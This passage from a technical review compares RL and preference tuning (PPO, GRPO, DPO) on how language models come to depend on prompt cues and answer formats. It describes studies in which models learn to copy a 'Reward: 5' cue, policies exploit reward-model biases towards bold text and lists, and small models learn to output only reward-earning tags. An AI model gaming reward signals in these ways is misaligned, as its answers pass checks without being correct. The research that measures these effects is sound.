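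The experiments in *Echo Chamber* show that the same RL algorithm and reward can lead to different answer formats, depending on the model's size and pretraining data. They do not measure sensitivity to the format of the question, because all the prompts had the same layout.

### Different instructions during training

The instruction in the training prompt can also steer a model towards one way of answering. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the same set of about 30,000 maths problems. Each copy received a different instruction: to think step by step, write a plan, write code, recall relevant knowledge, or use examples that the prompt did not contain. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the response inside the right tags.

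| Instruction | Base model with the instruction | After GRPO with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Think | 39.3% | 47.0% |
| Plan | 37.9% | 45.6% |
| Code | 37.5% | 46.6% |
| Knowledge | 40.2% | 44.0% |
| Examples | 26.1% | 47.6% |

These are averages over three maths tests, a coding test and a science test. The base model scored 40.6% without any of the instructions, so every instruction lowered its average until training made the model better at using it.

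The largest improvement in the table is 21.5 points, for the "examples" instruction. Part of it comes from the coding test, where the base model scored zero because it wrote no code that the test could parse. On the other four tests, the base model averaged 32.6% with the instruction, the same as without it. GRPO raised that average to 41.3%, a substantial gain but less than half the one in the table.

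The trained models often behaved as their instructions suggested. The "plan" model wrote numbered steps and then carried them out, while the "knowledge" model recalled definitions and formulas. But rewarding a model for using tags does not guarantee the matching behaviour. The "code" model often solved a problem in prose and then filled its code section with a comment that no code was needed. The "examples" model rarely mentioned examples and reasoned much like the "think" model.

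Because all the training problems were mathematical, the coding test measures transfer to a new task. The base model scored 72.6% on it, the copy trained to write code scored 78.0%, and the copy trained to plan scored 68.9%. Both copies were trained with the same problems, algorithm and reward scheme, so whether training helped or hurt depended on the instruction. Taveekitworachai and colleagues give one score per model and test, so their results do not show how a model trained to plan performs when a user asks it to write code.

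Smaller or weaker models sometimes learned only to produce the tags, because the reward for format competed with the reward for correct answers. After training with the "plan" instruction, Qwen2.5-3B formatted its responses correctly but neglected the answer, and its MATH-500 score fell from 49.4% to 0%. The usual "think" instruction did less harm but still lowered the 3B model's average from 31.9% to 24.5%.

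### New rules in a familiar prompt

The best-known claim in favour of RL is about new tasks. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then trained it further with either PPO or more SFT on one set of rules and tested the resulting models on another.

In the card game, the model must combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and was then tested on relative ones such as "left". The prompt stated the new rule in both tasks. The table gives accuracy under the new rules.

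| Task | Before further training | After PPO | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

PPO improved performance under the new rules every time, and SFT worsened it every time. The navigation scores after SFT are so low that the model was most likely still answering "north" where only "left" or "right" could be correct. A model that chose at random among the few permitted turns should be right more than 1.3% of the time. The SFT model may have kept much of its ability to navigate but lost the ability to express it in the new terms.

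These results don't show that PPO makes a model robust to layout, because the new rule changed the correct answer while the template stayed the same. Changing the colour of the cards is closer to a format change, since it doesn't affect the answer. Chu and colleagues trained on black suits and tested on red ones, and they report that RL generalized to such visual changes while SFT generalized poorly. This result is encouraging, but recognizing a red seven is a different problem from reading a logic puzzle in unfamiliar notation, where GRPO transferred poorly.

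The apparent conflict with Aissi and colleagues also comes from different standards. Chu and colleagues say RL generalizes if it raises the score under conditions outside the training, even if that score is still well below the score under the training conditions. Aissi and colleagues call a model overfitted when such a gap exists, even if the lower score has doubled. Their 780M model fits both descriptions, because PPO on the plain list roughly doubled its success in the other formulations but left it well below its success on the plain list.

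## Experiments that tune with DPO and test for learned cues and formats

DPO can make a model's answers depend on a detail of its training prompts, much as PPO did in Aissi and colleagues' text-game experiments. It can also teach a model to write in a certain format, such as bulleted lists. Researchers can detect the dependence only by changing the prompt, but the learned format can appear in answers to any prompt.

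### A cue that always marks the right answer

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, added a cue to multiple-choice questions and tuned models on them. In their layout, the question about eggs would look like this:

```
Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?
(A) chickens (Reward: 0)
(B) dogs (Reward: 5)
(C) frogs (Reward: 0)
(D) turtles (Reward: 0)
Answer:
```

During training, "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the right option. A model could therefore get every training question right either by knowing the answer or by copying the marked letter. To see which it had learned, Jia and Wu moved "(Reward: 5)" to a randomly chosen wrong option, such as frogs, and changed nothing else.

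This is a harsher test than a change of layout, because a person might reasonably read "(Reward: 5)" as a hint, but nobody would read a doubled colon that way.

Most of their experiments use SFT. After training on 8,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters picked the wrong option marked with a cue 97% to 100% of the time. Without the cues, they still answered 72% to 78% of questions correctly on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The nonsense label "Florp" worked as well as "Reward".

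How often the cue was right in training mattered far more than its name. On ARC, Qwen3-8B followed a misleading cue 95% of the time if the cue had always been right in training, and 5% if it had been right in half the examples. The dependence also carried over to other formats. A Qwen3-8B model trained only on "(Reward: 5)" followed misplaced star ratings, quality labels and numeric scores on 80% to 98% of questions.

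### The same cue under DPO

For the DPO experiment, Jia and Wu used the same 8,000 questions with the same perfectly reliable cue. The preferred response in each pair was the right letter, and the rejected one was a random wrong letter. They tuned Qwen3-8B with three values of $\beta$, three runs each, and tested it on 300 questions with misleading cues.

The test allowed only eight tokens, and the DPO models filled them with the start of their reasoning, so Jia and Wu could not use the models' written answers. They instead compared the scores that a model gives to each option letter as the next token. Capture is the share of questions on which the marked wrong letter scores highest.

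| Training | Capture with misleading cue | Same letter highest without cue | Right letter's lead without cue | Wrong letter's lead with misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99.0% | 6.0% | 14.1 | 18.9 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 80.9% | 6.0% | 14.9 | 24.2 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 61.9% | 14.0% | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Each lead is the average difference in score between the right letter and the wrong letter that Jia and Wu chose to mark. Each lead and each figure without a cue comes from a single run.

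At $\beta = 0.05$, adding the misleading cue raised the share of questions on which that wrong letter won from 6% to about 81%.

At $\beta = 0.5$, the readout returned A on all 300 questions, with or without a cue. A was the marked wrong option on 52 of them, so the resulting 17.3% does not indicate robustness. The figure was the same for Qwen3-8B before any of this tuning.

Part of the cause may be how Jia and Wu compute the scores. For each letter, they take the highest score among several possible first tokens. Some of these tokens begin with an opening bracket, and different letters can share them. That would explain why the right letter and the marked wrong letter had exactly equal scores on about 197 of the 300 questions. The training logs show that by the end of training, the $\beta = 0.5$ model ordered all its training pairs correctly relative to the reference, so it had learned something,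 possibly the cue, that this scoring method could not detect.

At $\beta = 0.1$, the readout still has a strong bias towards A. Without a cue, A scored highest on 221 to 229 of the 300 questions, depending on the run. This inflates capture, because a model that picks A regardless of the cue counts as captured whenever the marked wrong option is A. Jia and Wu therefore looked separately at the 248 questions where the marked wrong option was another letter, and found capture of 52% to 58%. So most of the 61.9% capture rate comes from the cue.

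Raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.1 seems to have weakened everything the model learned from the pairs, without shifting the balance from the cue towards knowledge. In the table, the right letter's lead without a cue and the wrong letter's lead with one both shrank by a factor of about seven. The lower capture therefore doesn't show that a larger $\beta$ protects a model from learning the cue. Jia and Wu have no finished answers from these models, so they can't say whether the lower capture came with good accuracy on questions without a cue.

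The option scores may also be a poor guide to what the models would write. Jia and Wu tuned another copy of Qwen3-8B with SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with no such cues. Its option scores favoured A on nearly every question, yet its written answers followed the misleading cue 59.7% of the time. Near-constant option scores can therefore miss a large effect on written answers. It is also unclear how much of the cue-following was new, because Qwen3-8B may already have tended to follow such labels before the DPO run. Jia and Wu did not report the original model's written answers on these questions.

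The SFT model's 99.0% is also hard to compare with the 80.9%, because SFT used a learning rate ten times as high. The questions, number of passes and adapter size (the adapter is a small set of added weights, the only ones trained) were the same. The gap could therefore come from the learning rate, the loss or both. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that DPO can produce strong dependence on a cue even when every preference label is correct.

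### Reward models that favour bold text and lists

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) traced how a bias towards a response format passes from preference data to the tuned model. The results are dated because they come from 2024 models, but the experiment controls the cause unusually well.

The researchers first measured bias in reward models using pairs of responses that were identical except that one had its bold text or list removed. An unbiased reward model should prefer each version about half the time. To see how easily a bias forms, they started with about 71,600 preference pairs that contained neither format, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version always won.

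| Training data for the reward model | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered data only | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| With 0.7% bold pairs added | 88.0% | Not reported |
| With 0.7% list pairs added | Not reported | 77.5% |

An addition of 0.7% is only about 500 pairs. The filtered data produced a slight preference for bold text even though they contained none.

Zhang and colleagues then used such reward models to tune language models. For offline DPO, which collects all its pairs before training, they sampled five responses to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and paired the response that the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The tuned models used bold text and lists more often than the original, which already used both often. This happened even with the reward model trained on the filtered data. Adding bold pairs to the reward model's data made the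 increase in bold text larger.

A second experiment started from an SFT model with weaker formatting tendencies and used a reward model biased towards both formats. It compared offline DPO with PPO and with iterative DPO, which builds new preference pairs from newly sampled responses in each of three rounds. PPO and iterative DPO amplified the formats more than offline DPO did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to continued sampling from the model during training, which lets these methods find and exploit the reward model's biases.

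The set-up allows another explanation, because the penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 0.1 for DPO but started at 0.01 for PPO. The ideal solution divides any bonus for bold text by $\beta$, so PPO could favor bold text much more strongly.

Iterative DPO could also move the model further from its starting point, because the researchers replaced the reference model after every round. In the ideal solution, each round adds the same shift in log-odds, so three rounds move the model three times as far as one. This fits their observation that the model after one round, with 20,000 prompts, was about as biased as the offline model trained on all 60,000. The extra bias in the later rounds could come from the new references, the new samples or both.

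### A formatting preference that barely changed the output

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) studied a naturally occurring bias, human annotators' preference for formatted responses. They used MultiPref, a set of about 31,000 judgements by 227 annotators, and counted a response as formatted if it contained Markdown, the plain-text symbols for headings, bold text and lists. The formatted response won with log-odds of 0.98, or about 73% of the time.

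At $\beta = 0.1$, a bias of that size would lead the ideal solution to use Markdown in almost every answer, but with ordinary DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct the rate only went from 0.583 to 0.618 ± 0.053. The same training lengthened the model's answers by 96 tokens, although annotators favoured long responses about as strongly as formatted ones.

The model had still learned to favour formatting, as a measure called the held-out gap shows. It uses the implicit reward of a response, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which records how far tuning has raised or lowered that response's probability. The model "predicts" an annotator's judgement correctly if the response that the annotator chose has the higher implicit reward. The gap is then

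$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy where only one response is formatted} - \text{accuracy on the other pairs},$$

with both accuracies computed on judgements that the researchers kept out of training. If a model has absorbed the annotators' taste for Markdown, this helps it only on pairs where one response has Markdown and the other doesn't, so the gap is positive. Accuracies of 66.6% and 60%, for example, would give a gap of 0.066. That is the gap Ferrara and colleagues found after DPO, with an uncertainty of ±0.025. They found almost the same gap, 0.067, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the rate of Markdown again hardly moved.

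A gap of zero would mean "no bias" only if we assume that the two kinds of pair are otherwise equally easy to predict. The gap also measures a preference between existing responses, while the Markdown rate measures what the model writes. A small preference of that kind may not be enough to change how the model begins its own responses.

Their correction, bias-adjusted DPO, adds one term to the loss:

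$$-\log \sigma\big(u + \theta(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big).$$

Here $u$ is the quantity inside the logistic function in the ordinary DPO loss. $\delta_w$ is 1 if the preferred response contains Markdown and 0 if not, and $\delta_l$ is the same for the rejected response. Training fits $\theta$ to the annotators' taste for Markdown, and $\theta$ can be a single number for all annotators or a separate one for each.

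The new term changes how strongly each pair updates the model. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.98 and $u$ is still 0. A pair in which the formatted response won gets a weight of 0.27, a pair in which it lost gets 0.73, and a pair with no difference in formatting keeps the usual 0.5. Since formatted responses win 73% of the pairs that differ in formatting, the many small updates towards Markdown balance the fewer large updates away from it.

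The correction reduced the gap in the 0.5B model from 0.066 to 0.004 with a single $\theta$, and to 0.000 with one $\theta$ per annotator. The rate of Markdown stayed close to the reference model's. In the 8B model, both versions cut the gap to 0.033, but the uncertainty is at least as large as that figure.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from the judgements alone whether Markdown made the responses better or all the annotators simply liked it, because each judgement is equally likely under either explanation. The developer therefore has to decide whether to call the preference a bias. By default, the correction keeps the reference model's rate of Markdown, whether or not that rate is desirable.

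A preference of similar strength can have a much clearer effect after DPO. In another of their datasets, every response ended with a signature, and simulated annotators favoured women's names with an average log-odds of about 1. DPO raised the 0.5B model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96, and the correction brought it back to about 0.55. The effect may be clearer than with Markdown because the name is a single choice at a fixed place in the response, while Markdown depends on many choices throughout.

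### Correcting length and changing formatting

Ferrara and colleagues also tested R-DPO, an existing variant that penalises long responses. With the penalty set to the strength its designers published, R-DPO shortened the 0.5B model's answers to 138 tokens, compared with 289 for the reference model, and raised the rate of Markdown to 0.70. Ferrara and colleagues describe this as pressure moving from length to formatting. If longer answers no longer earn a higher reward, a model can still gain by adding formatting, which annotators also like.

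The only evidence for this shift comes from the strong penalty, which had also damaged the model. With a penalty a quarter as strong, the rate of Markdown was 0.634, well within the uncertainty of DPO's rate, and the formatting gap fell slightly below zero. SamPO, another method aimed at length, left the formatting gap at 0.053, close to DPO's. Correcting length did not reliably correct formatting, but it did not always make it worse.

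### The language of the prompt in preference pairs

Anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels from the DPO loss, so the prompt affects DPO through its relation to the two responses. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested one such relation, the match between the language of the prompt and the languages of the responses.

The researchers translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages and had EuroLLM-9B write 64 responses to each prompt in each language. A reward model scored the responses, and the researchers paired the best with one that scored about two standard deviations below average. The two responses in a pair could be in different languages. They built three versions of the data, with the prompt in the language of the preferred response, in a random language, or in the language of the rejected response. The table gives the change in average benchmark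 score after DPO, in points.

| Test language | Prompt matches preferred response | Random | Prompt matches rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| German | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| English | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| French | +0.8 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Italian | −1.3 | +3.6 | +7.3 |

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that the prompt should match the preferred response. Results in six of the seven languages support this, but the Italian results show the opposite by a wide margin. The researchers attribute this to the small number of Italian tests and the high variance among them. Without a repeat on a second model, the exception is hard to dismiss.

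The language match probably acts as a cue, like the label in Jia and Wu's experiment. When the prompt is in the same language as the rejected response but not the preferred one, training on the pair rewards the model for switching languages. When the prompt is in the same language as the preferred response, training rewards staying in the user's language, which tests usually require. The benchmark scores don't confirm this, because they don't show how often the models answered in the wrong language.

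They also don't measure sensitivity to the prompt's language, because each language had its own set of tests. Measuring that would require asking each model the same questions in several languages and counting how often its answer changed.

### PPO and DPO on the same preference data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* gives the broadest head-to-head comparison, applying both methods to the same starting model, Tülu 2 13B, with the same five preference datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across six areas of ability. It scored 1.3 points higher on reasoning and 2.9 higher on coding, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

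PPO's lead on reasoning depends heavily on one dataset. With the same algorithms and starting model, the lead was 5.4 points on Nectar, a set of AI-generated preferences, but averaged about 0.3 points across the other four datasets.

The PPO models were far more likely than the DPO models to reason step by step on maths and reasoning problems, even when the prompt gave no examples of it. The researchers suggest that this could explain PPO's lead on reasoning. It might also make PPO models depend less on how they are prompted, since a model that already reasons step by step has less to gain from being asked to. The researchers did not test this by giving both kinds of model the same questions with and without the request.

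Jia and Wu's is the only experiment above that measures sensitivity to the prompt, because it changes the prompt while keeping the question the same.

| Study | Change to a test question's prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Wu | Cue removed or moved to a wrong option | Scores of the option letters |
| Zhang, Xiong and colleagues | None | Bold text and lists in the output |
| Ferrara and colleagues | None | Markdown and length in the output, and preference between existing responses |
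| Zhang, Basirat and Elliott | None | Benchmark scores after training on different language pairings |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | None | Benchmark scores, and how often models reason step by step |

None of these studies tunes one model with PPO and another with DPO and then compares how much their answers change across prompt formats. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues come closest on format, but they compare only the form of the output, under penalties of different strength. Their finding that PPO amplified lists and bold text more than offline DPO did is not evidence that PPO makes a model more sensitive to prompt format.

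## Tuning aimed at making answers independent of format

The standard PPO, DPO and GRPO objectives don't directly reward a model for giving the same answer in two formats, but developers can add such a reward. Aissi and colleagues used a contrastive loss for a similar purpose, but applied it to the model's internal representations, while the methods below work on its responses.

### How Permutation-Aware GRPO links reordered questions

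Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, changed GRPO so that all versions of a question share one comparison group. A training step goes like this:

1. Reorder the options. Judging tasks, in which the model picks the better of two replies, appear in both orders. Four-option questions appear in five of the 24 possible orders: the four rotations (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) and the reverse, DCBA.
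2. Sample eight responses to each version, and translate each chosen letter back into the option it stands for.
3. Give each response +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, with smaller terms for length and layout.
4. Add 1 for consistency or subtract 1 for inconsistency. With two options, each response has a partner under the other order, and both gain if they chose the same option. With four options, a response gains if it matches the single most common choice among all 40 responses.
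5. Compute advantages and update the model as in ordinary GRPO, but compare each response's reward with those of the whole group instead of one version's.

Suppose the question about eggs has only two options, dogs and frogs, and the model answers it four times with the options in each order. With dogs first, it picks A all four times, which is right. With frogs first, it picks A three times and B once. The numbers below leave out the length and layout terms.

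| Responses | Choice | Correctness | Consistency | Advantage, ordinary GRPO | Advantage, shared group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs first, three responses | A (dogs) | +1 | −1 | 0 | +0.16 |
| Dogs first, one response | A (dogs) | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1.44 |
| Frogs first, three responses | A (frogs) | −1 | −1 | −0.58 | −1.12 |
| Frogs first, one response | B (dogs) | +1 | +1 | +1.73 | +1.44 |

Ordinary GRPO already discourages the model from habitually picking A here. An answer that changes with the order of the options must be wrong in at least one order, so a correctness reward indirectly penalises inconsistency. Zheng and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that ordinary GRPO takes no account of reordering.

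The shared group matters most when the model always picks the same letter. If it picks A all eight times, ordinary GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero, whereas the shared group gives the four right responses +1 and the four wrong ones −1.

The consistency reward has two weaknesses. First, it adds noise. In the table, one of the four dogs-first responses gets nine times the advantage of the others only because of its partner. Second, it doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. If most of the 40 responses to a four-option question share a wrong answer, each scores −1 for correctness and +1 for consistency, while a right answer in the minority scores +1 and −1, so both total 0. If the consistency reward counted double, the wrong majority would score higher. When Zheng and colleagues doubled it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell on all seven tests, by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

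### Accuracy and consistency on seven tests

Zheng and colleagues took their training data from the MMLU training set and from human votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' replies. They kept only items on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its answer when they reordered the options.

They then tested three models on four judging tests and three multiple-choice tests, with the answers in every possible order. For judging, consistency is the share of pairs on which the model makes the same choice in both orders. For multiple choice, it is the share of the 24 orders in which the model makes its most common choice. The table gives accuracy, then consistency, each averaged over the seven tests using the published scores.

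| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary GRPO | Permutation-Aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.9% / 43.6% | 66.1% / 74.9% | 68.7% / 78.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% / 66.9% | 70.0% / 79.0% | 74.7% / 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.7% / 79.7% | 79.1% / 87.2% | 79.8% / 88.0% |

The new method improved consistency over ordinary GRPO in all 21 combinations of model and test, and improved accuracy in 19. But ordinary GRPO on the same reordered questions alone produced 68% to 90% of the total gain in consistency.

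Some of Llama's gain came from a change in the prompt. Its scores before tuning are for direct answers, but its scores after permutation-aware tuning are for step-by-step reasoning. When prompted to reason, the untuned model averaged 59.6% accuracy and 66.7% consistency, so the prompt change accounts for about 23 of the 35 points of added consistency.

A few accuracy figures are inconsistent with the other reported scores. On JudgeBench, the tuned Llama model was right in both orders on 32.4% of pairs and changed its choice on 41.7%. A changed choice can be right in only one order, so accuracy averaged over both orders could be at most 53.3%, but the reported figure is 57.1%. For Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO, the TinyMMLU accuracy is too low to match the other two scores. Unreadable replies or misprints might explain these discrepancies, but the consistency results are safer evidence than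 the accuracy figures.

The training covered both judging and four-option questions, so none of the seven tests is an entirely new kind of task. The benefit does, however, extend to questions from outside the training source. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from another source, consistency rose by 1.6, 9.2 and 0.8 points over ordinary GRPO in the three models. On TinyMMLU, which comes from the same collection as the training questions, it rose by 4.0, 4.9 and 0.4 points.

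Transfer to new formats is less certain. In training, the labels always ran in alphabetical order while the option texts moved. Zheng and colleagues also tested the tuned Llama model by moving only the labels or only the positions. On PreferenceBench, consistency was 87.2% with the usual reordering, 62.8% when only labels moved and 66.9% when only positions moved. On ARC, accuracy was 89.3% with the usual reordering and about 81% in each of the other two tests. These drops resemble the prompt overfitting in Aissi and colleagues' text games. But Zheng and colleagues give no such scores for the untuned model or for ordinary GRPO, so the tuning may have caused the weakness or merely failed to remove it.

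Rewriting the instructions changed the tuned model's bias scores only slightly. That was an easy test, though, because the new instructions told the model to ignore the order and labels of the answers.

### C2PO and consistency alignment

*C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) used preference optimisation to discourage shortcuts, such as favouring a position, a longer reply or a social stereotype. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote sound reasoning for the right answer, then rewrote it to reach a wrong answer through a named shortcut. This produced 15,388 training examples from six datasets.

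The loss scores each response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$. If $\Delta$ is the score of $r^+$ minus the score of $r^-$, the loss is

$$-\lambda \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-\lambda)\max(0,\, \delta - \Delta)^2.$$

The first term resembles DPO without a reference model. The second penalizes the model until $\Delta$ reaches $\delta$. With the published settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$, that would require the tokens of $r^+$ to be about 22,000 times as likely as those of $r^-$, on a geometric average, so in practice the penalty probably never stops applying.

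This loss does not compare two formats of a question, and neither do the tests. Feng and colleagues measured position bias through agreement ratios on two judging datasets, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, but did not report how often a verdict changed when the replies were swapped. Both datasets also supplied training examples. On MT-Bench, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat reached 79.9% agreement whether it was tuned with C2PO or with CPO, an existing preference method.

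Results on new datasets were mixed. On StereoSet, a test of stereotypes, C2PO scored 3.2 points higher than CPO with LLaMA-2 and the same as CPO with a 14B DeepSeek model. On WinoBias, every method scored about 50%. The paper also gives two different scores, 98.1% and 65.9%, for the DeepSeek model on MNLI, a language-inference test. C2PO may reduce some shortcuts, but the paper provides little evidence about prompt format.

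An older method, described in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2024; not the Zhao who led either earlier study), trained directly on varied wording. It began with SFT on about ten paraphrases of each task's instruction, all with the same target response. The model then answered each input under the different paraphrases and graded its own responses against the reference answer: 0 for the wrong type of answer, 1 for the right type but wrong content, and 2 for a right answer. A ranking loss raised the probability of responses graded 2 relative to lower-graded ones, and a further SFT term trained on the best response.

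Zhao and colleagues tested this on 56 tasks outside the training data, each with ten newly paraphrased instructions. GPT-4 judged whether pairs of responses agreed.

| Model | Original | Ordinary SFT | SFT with paraphrases | After the ranking stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 64.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 79.6% | 80.2% | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 81.1% |
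| Llama 2 13B | 71.5% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 81.0% |

Each stage improved every model, although ordinary SFT produced most of the gain in Llama 2 7B. The models are old, but the test is broader than the others because both the tasks and the wording were new. It did not cover changes in layout. Language models wrote all the paraphrases, so users' wording might vary more.

| Method | Data | Training signal | Test on unseen formats |
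|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation-Aware GRPO | Reordered judging and multiple-choice items | Correctness, and agreement across orders | Labels or positions moved alone, rewritten instructions |
| C2PO | Sound reasoning paired with shortcut reasoning | Preference for the sound reasoning | None that changes only the format |
| Consistency alignment | Paraphrased task instructions | Same target for all paraphrases, then preference for right answers | New paraphrases on new tasks |

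### The two factors in a bias score

A lower bias score can mean that fewer answers change with the order, or that the changed answers no longer favour one letter. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate the two. Their score is the standard deviation, across letters, of how often a model picks each letter. If every option appears equally often in every position, then

$$\mathrm{std}(f) = \mathrm{FL} \times \mathrm{std}(g).$$

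Here $f$ is the share of all answers that choose each letter. FL is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order. The share $g$ is the same as $f$ but counts only the questions that flip, and its standard deviation is the positional skew. If a model always chooses "dogs", it picks each letter equally often as "dogs" moves around, so only questions that flip can make the shares uneven.

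Two models can have the same bias score even if one flips four times as often as the other. Suppose one model flips on 40% of four-option questions and picks A on about 44% of those, while another flips on 10% and always picks A on those. If the other letters share the remaining answers equally, both models pick A 32.5% of the time overall and have a bias score of 0.043.

Mitigations can change one factor without changing the other. Ok and colleagues compared two training-free methods on 41 open-weight models. PriDe estimates how much a model favours each option letter and divides that preference out of the probabilities. The reversal product method runs each question with its options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the largest product.

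Accuracy varied by 16.7 points depending on the position of the right answer. PriDe narrowed that range to 9.6 points and the reversal product to 8.2. PriDe mainly reduced the skew, since 3.5% of questions stopped flipping but 2.7% started. Under the reversal product, 15.9% stopped and 0.9% started.

Ok and colleagues found that tuned releases usually flip less than their base models, but the remaining flips can favour certain letters more strongly. A higher bias score after tuning can therefore accompany more stable answers. The bias score and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in 16% of the comparisons where both changes were statistically clear.

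When a model's answers vary from one run to the next, its flip rate needs to be compared with how often its answers change when the same prompt is repeated. For GPT-6.1 Sol, repeating the prompt changed 1.7% of answers and reordering the options changed 1.6%, so the flips after reordering are weak evidence that the model is sensitive to order.

The formula also applies to the judging results for Permutation-Aware GRPO. Zheng and colleagues report the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters that hold the right answer. With two options and both orders tested, dividing this standard deviation by the flip rate gives the skew, which can be at most 0.5. The calculation is approximate and assumes that their figure covers both orders. The table compares ordinary and Permutation-Aware GRPO in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

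| Test | Flip rate | Positional skew | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 19.4% → 12.0% | 0.19 → 0.16 | 15.2% → 16.3% |
| JudgeBench | 43.9% → 41.7% | 0.14 → 0.22 | 27.9% → 25.9% |
| PreferenceBench | 14.9% → 12.8% | 0.38 → 0.38 | 8.8% → 7.4% |
| RewardBench | 23.1% → 17.3% | 0.10 → 0.11 | 15.4% → 20.4% |

The permutation-aware changes lowered the flip rate on all four tests but had no consistent effect on the skew. This fits the training signal, which rewards agreement but does not directly penalise a preference for a letter. On JudgeBench, the combined score rose from 0.060 to 0.092 even though fewer answers flipped.

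C2PO's tests did not track each question's answer across option orders, so its flip rate and skew are unknown. The agreement rate for consistency alignment is closer to a flip rate. Skew has no direct counterpart in consistency alignment, because most of the variation is in wording rather than option position.

### Consistent but wrong answers

Rewarding a model for giving the same answer when replies or options are reordered could produce consistent errors. A judge that always prefers the longer reply is consistent across orders, and so is a model that always picks the same wrong option.

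The last column of the table shows that this happened to some extent. On RewardBench, consistency rose by 5.8 points, but the share of pairs the model judged correctly in both orders rose by only 0.8. The other 5 points came from consistent errors. The MT-Bench result looks much better, with 6.3 of the 7.4 points coming from correct judgements. Across the three models and four judging tests, consistent errors rose in six of the 12 comparisons with ordinary GRPO and fell in the other six.

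The reversal product had a similar side effect without any training. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions with a stable wrong answer by 6.2 points. About two in five of the questions whose answers stopped flipping ended up with a wrong answer.

The most direct control is to report both the share of questions that a model gets right in every order and the share on which it gives the same wrong answer in every order. Zheng and colleagues' "consistent accuracy" is the first of these shares for judging tasks. For multiple choice, however, it is the share of questions on which the most common answer over the 24 orders is right, so a model can score high even if its answers often change with the order.

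A second control changes the content of the question and keeps the format fixed. If the question about dogs and frogs is changed to ask which animal *does* lay eggs, the answer should change to frogs. A model that answers "dogs" to both versions fails this test, even if its answers are consistent across option orders.

For open-ended answers, someone has to check correctness separately from agreement. Zhao and colleagues graded responses from Vicuna-13B before and after their full training, using cases where the two models' responses differed. They marked 14% of the original model's responses as correct and 44% of the trained model's. This suggests that the trained model did not become more consistent just by repeating the same mistakes, though the researchers did the grading themselves and an independent check would be stronger evidence.

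## Scoring and prompting controls: how much of a gain is format

When a model writes out its answer, its score depends on both the answer and the answer extractor. Tuning can therefore raise measured accuracy just by moving the answer to where the extractor searches. Researchers have tested for this by scoring the same outputs twice, by giving base models a better prompt or some practice at the task, and by training with rewards that don't depend on correctness. These are all RLVR experiments, so they provide only indirect evidence about preference tuning.

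### The same answer in two places

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared base models with models that other groups had trained from them by RLVR, with no SFT in between. One question from the ARC-Challenge science test asks for a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The RL model, from the public SimpleRL-Zoo release, ends with "Anna's average speed is `\boxed{B}`." (`\boxed{}` is a math typesetting command that draws a box around its contents.) Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers marks the base model's answer wrong.

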